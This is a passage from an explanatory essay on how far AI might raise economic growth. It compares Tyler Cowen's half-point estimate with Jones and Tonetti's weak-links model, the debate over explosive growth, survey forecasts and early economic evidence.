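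But the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work do nothing afterward. If they instead moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double. Output would rise by 48% even with no new capital, or 1.3 points a year over 30 years. If investment eventually doubled the capital too, output would be about 2.4 times its old level. An accountant can't become an electrician immediately, but most of the workforce turns over within 30 years.

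### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might unfold. To estimate how fast it has gone so far, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points.

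One simulation assumes that the past pattern in private business as a whole continues. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In both, automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which leads to more automation. The January abstract, which Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution under the title *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put output in 2060 at 19% above trend, and the March version lowered this to 13%. The figures below are from Jones's slides of 1 May 2026.

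| Simulation | Year | Growth per year | Income per person compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past automation continues | 2040 | 2.3% | 1.04 times |
| | 2060 | 2.6% | 1.15 times |
| | 2080 | 3.0% | 1.38 times |
| Whole economy like computers | 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| | 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |

For several decades, the slower simulation shows a smaller gain in output than Cowen's estimate, which would leave output about 22% higher by 2060 if the extra half point a year began in 2020. The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the long-run US rate, so its dates can't be right, though the acceleration could still happen later. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect a mixture.

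ChatGPT's judgements are weak evidence for either. If the true rate of automation in private business was half its estimate, the lower bound on machines' yearly advantage would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the model could no longer establish that automation caused most past growth.

Growth over the very long run depends on how far machines take over the last few tasks. In the March version, if people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth in the slower simulation climbs toward 19% a year, though this takes a very long time.

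In the slower simulation, nobody could use growth data to tell these futures apart for the next 75 years. If the economy behaves like the computer industry, the difference shows up much sooner. In the March version, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that growth accelerates until the model no longer applies. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, also find that growth can explode even though the last human tasks disappear very slowly.

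The model supports Cowen's claim that a few slow tasks can hold back an economy full of highly capable machines, possibly for decades, but it doesn't support a permanent boost of only half a point a year. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February talk by Jones and Tonetti as predicting that explosive growth may come after a 75-year delay. Cowen has also argued that standard growth models don't capture what AI is, so he can use the model's logic about scarce tasks, but its numbers shouldn't make him much more confident in his own estimate.

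### Where the model may be too slow

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing about the model is particularly "AI" and that an economist ten years ago would have recognized its parts. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion, but real companies would direct their research at whatever was holding them back. As other tasks became cheap, most income would go to the people doing the remaining ones, and anyone who could automate those would make a fortune. I find no answer to this in the simulations, where the order and relative difficulty of the tasks never change.

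Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which companies could build in any number. Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely in any task the machines do cheaply enough, so digital workers would matter mainly by taking over many tasks at once. His point about tools is a bigger departure from their model, in which either a person or a machine does each task alone, so better machines never make a person faster at a task. A nurse with an AI assistant is a counterexample, and AI that helps people with the slowest tasks would loosen the constraint on growth.

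Jones and Tonetti also keep the list of tasks fixed, so firms can find new ways of doing an old task, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox, but can't drop it altogether. Yet email mostly made sorting letters unnecessary rather than automating it. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model firms that rearrange production so that AI carries out several steps in a row. A firm may then give AI a step that a person does better, because handing the work back and forth takes too much time and effort. In this model, small improvements in AI can bring disproportionately large gains.

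Reorganisation of this kind would work like a higher σ. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from automating cognitive work from 19% to 50%. But firms also reorganised around electricity and computers, so estimates from past data already include some of this flexibility. A somewhat higher σ is plausible, but there is little evidence yet that it is close to 1.

Today's cost shares may also be misleading. Software's 2% share covers only what software does now. A program that could prepare a company's accounts or argue its tax case would replace work that is now counted under accounting and law, so the relevant share would be much larger. The cognitive-work example avoids most of this problem and is the better test of advanced AI.

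Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak at the Manifest conference, accepts much of the model but expects automation to happen much faster. In a July 2026 post, he predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster simulation. He notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. He also expects robots to match a typical human at general labour around the end of this decade.

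Bayesian Investor's evidence is much stronger for cognitive work than for physical work. He relies on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete on a computer, and asserts that the trend carries over to robots. Self-driving cars, an example in Jones's slides, are a less encouraging precedent. They are still a work in progress more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA challenge, a race for robot vehicles run by a US military research agency. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing jobs such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night for at least several more decades. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those jobs are needed for growth.

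He adds that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human. That goes too far, because a shortage of energy can limit output just as a shortage of electricians can, and he expects energy to do so after 2030. But a shortage of something other than people could ease faster. Raising and training an electrician takes about 20 years, while a factory could turn out robots that build power stations in far less time, as long as the sites have been approved.

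## The case for explosive growth and the evidence so far

The case for explosive growth starts from the possibility that factories could make robots that build power stations and more factories. Today a firm can buy another machine but can't manufacture another worker, so the number of people limits how fast output can rise. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, firms could build labour the way they build capital.

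### How the loop works

Suppose machines do all the work, and $100 worth of machines produces $50 of output a year. Their owners reinvest 30% of that output, or $15, and $5 worth of machines wears out. The stock of machines then grows by $10, or 10% a year, and output grows at the same rate. If better designs let the same machines produce a third more, reinvestment rises to $20 and the stock grows by 15% a year. This faster growth lasts, whereas in today's economy such an improvement speeds up growth only for a while, because the extra machines run short of people to operate them.

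Better designs come from research. Economists describe research with an idea production function, of which a simple version is

yearly percentage improvement in technology = c × R ÷ A^β

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. While people do the research, R can't outgrow the population for long. If AI does it, R can grow as fast as output. Suppose output and research effort both double while technology improves by a third. The next improvement then comes faster if β is below about 2.4. If β is higher, ideas get harder to find faster than researchers multiply, and the loop loses much of its force.

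Suppose an economy starts out growing at 10% a year, and each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 1.5. Output first doubles in about 7 years, then in 4.7, then in 3.1. After 15 years the economy is eight times its original size, while one growing at 2% is only 35% larger. If the pattern continued, output would become infinite after about 21 years, so the pattern has to break before then. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. The dispute is over how far growth gets before such limits stop it.

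Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of the research group Epoch AI, argued in a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy that a human version of this loop has run before (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection*). More people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. Michael Kremer, who devised the O-ring model, favours this reading of history. Population can grow by only a few percent a year, and Besiroglu thinks this is why growth settled near 2%. In his account, 150 years of great inventions, including electricity and computers, left the growth rate where it was because they never replaced workers completely. He admits that the historical data can be unreliable.

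Several economists and AI researchers have built the loop into formal models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites three: Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff driven by computing power, a 2025 model by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in which automated research causes an explosive acceleration. Epoch AI's model can produce growth of about 30% a year, according to *On not feeling the AGI*.

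Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade. He put the chance of it at 65% if AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, one speaker who also takes the loop seriously says he is "quite unsure" that even a system as good as humans at everything and cheap to run would push growth above 30%.

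### If some tasks still need people

Clancy's main objection applies the bottleneck argument to invention. Suppose inventors must complete a long list of tasks to keep the economy growing at 2%, and each task takes 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they free can cover the extra hours on the rest, and growth stays at 2%. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

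Besiroglu replies that partial automation could still raise output ten- or a hundredfold, even if people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks. Under the weak-links formula, if machines supply three quarters of tasks without limit and the displaced workers all move to the remaining quarter, output rises by a factor of 4^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This factor is about 7 at σ = 0.3, 16 at σ = 0.5 and 100 at σ = 0.7. To get a tenfold to hundredfold gain, σ must therefore be about 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use a lower value, 0.3, which still gives a sevenfold gain.

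The speed of automation then matters more than σ. A sevenfold gain over 30 years adds almost 7% a year to growth. Over a century, the same gain adds 2% a year, which is about what past automation has delivered. Besiroglu himself says that to rule out explosive growth, a sceptic has to show that automation will take something like a century.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to hold back explosive growth. Some jobs leave no written record to train an AI on, so a robot might have to learn them at the speed of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow. Audiences want to see human performers, and carmakers often have to sell through dealers. Much intelligence also goes into zero-sum contests, such as advertising wars and patent disputes, where better AI on both sides may achieve nothing. He doesn't think any one of these bottlenecks would stop explosive growth, but thinks that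 together they probably would.

Besiroglu answers that researchers with abundant resources could run many experiments at once. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs in one year instead of testing them one at a time. This works well for rockets, but not for long drug trials. He also sets a sensible test for claims that a scarce material will limit growth. The material must be vital, have no substitute even with much better technology, and be so scarce that a huge effort couldn't increase the supply tenfold. Few materials obviously pass this test, though human approval might pass it where the law requires it.

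The disagreement with Cowen is over whether AI will assist people or replace them in every essential task, including physical ones. Bayesian Investor thinks the date of human-level robots explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones. He expects them around 2030 and reads Jones's slower simulation as implying the 2040s or later. Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, has moved some way toward Cowen's view of intelligence. He told Patel that calling the coming change an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion", since many other things had to improve alongside raw power. Unlike Cowen, he still expects whatever must improve alongside AI to improve quickly.

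### Whether more workers would mean more growth

Patel raised the loop with Cowen as a question about population. Jones had told the same conference that population is the main input in his growth model, and AI would be like adding billions of people. Cowen said he didn't find the model very predictive. He argued that far more people have real purchasing power than before, yet most fields had become less innovative until about four years earlier. He thinks the quality of the best people and institutions matters more, and gave the example of Renaissance Florence, which had only about 60,000 people. When Patel asked what would happen if the world's labour force doubled tomorrow, Cowen said he expected energy use to double eventually but wasn't sure growth would change noticeably.

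He has a point about the long-run growth rate. In models like Jones's, a single doubling of research effort raises the level of technology but doesn't permanently speed up growth. His answer is much less convincing for output. Twice as many workers would produce roughly twice as much once they had enough tools and buildings. If equipping them took 30 years, growth would be 2.3 percentage points a year higher during that time. Human newcomers would also consume what they produced, so nobody else need become richer. AI workers would use up only what it took to build and power them, leaving the rest for other people, and their number could double more than once.

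Florence shows that how talented people work together can matter more than how many there are, though hundreds of other cities produced nothing comparable. Rulers who envied Florence couldn't copy it, but a company that finds an unusually productive team of AIs doing research can run a thousand copies of that team.

Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the world has already added a great many researchers, which complicates the idea that more researchers bring more growth. This record seems to support Cowen, but Clancy's example also accounts for it, because if each discovery takes more hours than the last, a steadily growing research workforce only keeps growth constant. Nobody has yet seen research effort double every year or two across the whole economy, so the past can't show what would happen if it did.

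Patel also asked how Cowen could believe that fixing institutions such as the US National Institutes of Health would raise growth while billions of smart, conscientious workers would barely matter. Cowen answered that most inputs have diminishing returns. The two beliefs are compatible if good institutions are scarce and intelligence isn't. Critics have compared his position to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to do. They argue that people would find new uses for cheap intelligence, as they did for cheap computing. Cowen can accept this, because he claims only that each extra unit of intelligence is worth less than the last. But its value would have to fall very fast for billions of extra minds to add only half a point a year to growth, and he gives no measurement of how fast it falls.

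The same critics suspect that Cowen has a fairly weak AI in mind. That is unfair to his view of its intellect, since he told Patel he wouldn't be shocked if a model regularly beat human experts at hard economics questions within three years. But the loop also requires machines that can run companies and rewire buildings, which is much harder than beating experts at questions.

### Half a point among the forecasts

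Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of hundreds. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on growth of 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add half a percent in total over a decade, according to a talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026). Cowen expects about that much every year.

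Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, follow three scenarios to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. AI does more cognitive work in each successive scenario, and displaced office workers have to look for other jobs.

| Forecast | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.5% extra in total | a decade |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | under 0.5 points extra a year; GDP 1.6% higher | by 2030 |
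| Cowen | 0.5 points extra a year | 30 to 40 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | GDP 8.3% higher | by 2030 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4% to 5% a year | 10 to 15 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15% a year; GDP 32% higher | by 2030 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year or more | the decade ahead |

Cowen's extra half point a year would make GDP about 2% higher after four years, slightly more than in the modest scenario. In that scenario, AI does only 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were close to the substantial scenario. About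 10% held views that matched the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues reaches 15% growth without advances in robotics, which they leave out, and with little help from faster research, which physical tasks still hold back in 2030. They also leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so they call their figures for innovation a likely lower bound. Most of the growth comes from the very rapid automation of office work, which can raise output only so far. With their σ of 0.5, the weak-links formula implies that unlimited AI in all cognitive work would triple output, provided that displaced workers found other jobs and the stock of capital doubled. At 15% a year, output would triple in about eight years. To keep growing at that pace afterward, the economy would need robots, much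 faster research, or both.

Korinek and Jones now both work at Anthropic, and Alex Imas has joined Google, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. Jones is on leave from Stanford, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* from SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute. AI companies benefit when investors expect a boom, which is a reason for some caution about the extreme scenario. That concern doesn't apply to Jones's work on weak links, which suggests slower growth.

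Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and growth of 2.5% a year, the same as Cowen's figure. Even the median forecast among AI company employees was far below those that Moll and Imas quote. But most of the gains Cowen expects would come after 2030, as would most of the growth expected from the loop. The experts disagreed much more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

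### What the economy shows so far

By early 2026, companies had reported few signs of a boom. Nick Bloom and his coauthors used central bank surveys to question 6,000 executives. According to a summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, about 70% of firms used AI but reported little effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even so, they expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three years. If productivity had been growing by 1% a year, that would add a percentage point a year, twice Cowen's estimate. Executives know their own plans, but widespread optimism about AI may also have influenced their forecasts.

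AI can also raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive. Statisticians count a data centre as investment when a company builds it, even if its computers never do anything useful. They subtract the value of imported chips, which were produced abroad. A construction boom can therefore raise growth for a few years and then fade. To test Cowen's forecast, economists need to know whether the firms that use AI produce more with the same workers and equipment.

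Korinek and colleagues say the muted effects on jobs so far could mean either that AI's economic effects are small or that the economy is at the very start of the extreme scenario. Almost all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how rapidly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are increasing, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

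An extra half a point of annual growth would be much harder to detect than growth of 15%, which would be obvious. If growth normally varies by about two percentage points from year to year, economists would need around 60 years of data to be confident that the average had risen by half a point. They could therefore refute the most optimistic forecasts fairly soon but could hardly confirm Cowen's in his lifetime. Clancy suggested that he and Besiroglu meet again once GDP per person has tripled, which would take 44 years at 2.5% growth and six years at 20%.

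### What slow growth would not rule out

AI could become extremely capable while GDP grows at its usual pace. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* therefore argues against the common practice of measuring AI takeoff by GDP growth. If governments keep AI from changing housing or medicine, very strong systems could exist without making everybody rich. Anyone who waits for a surge in GDP before taking AI's capabilities seriously might wait too long. In the worst case, output would stay on trend until a powerful system caused a catastrophe.

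Jones argues that weak links may slow AI's benefits but speed up its risks. Machines have to take over the vast majority of the weak links to accelerate growth, but someone may need to break only one to do great harm. He gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix their weaknesses, and many important systems have backups, so one failure need not bring everything down. But attackers can start using AI without waiting for institutional approval. Banks, hospitals and government offices have to adopt the defences, and Cowen expects much of the economy to adopt AI slowly.
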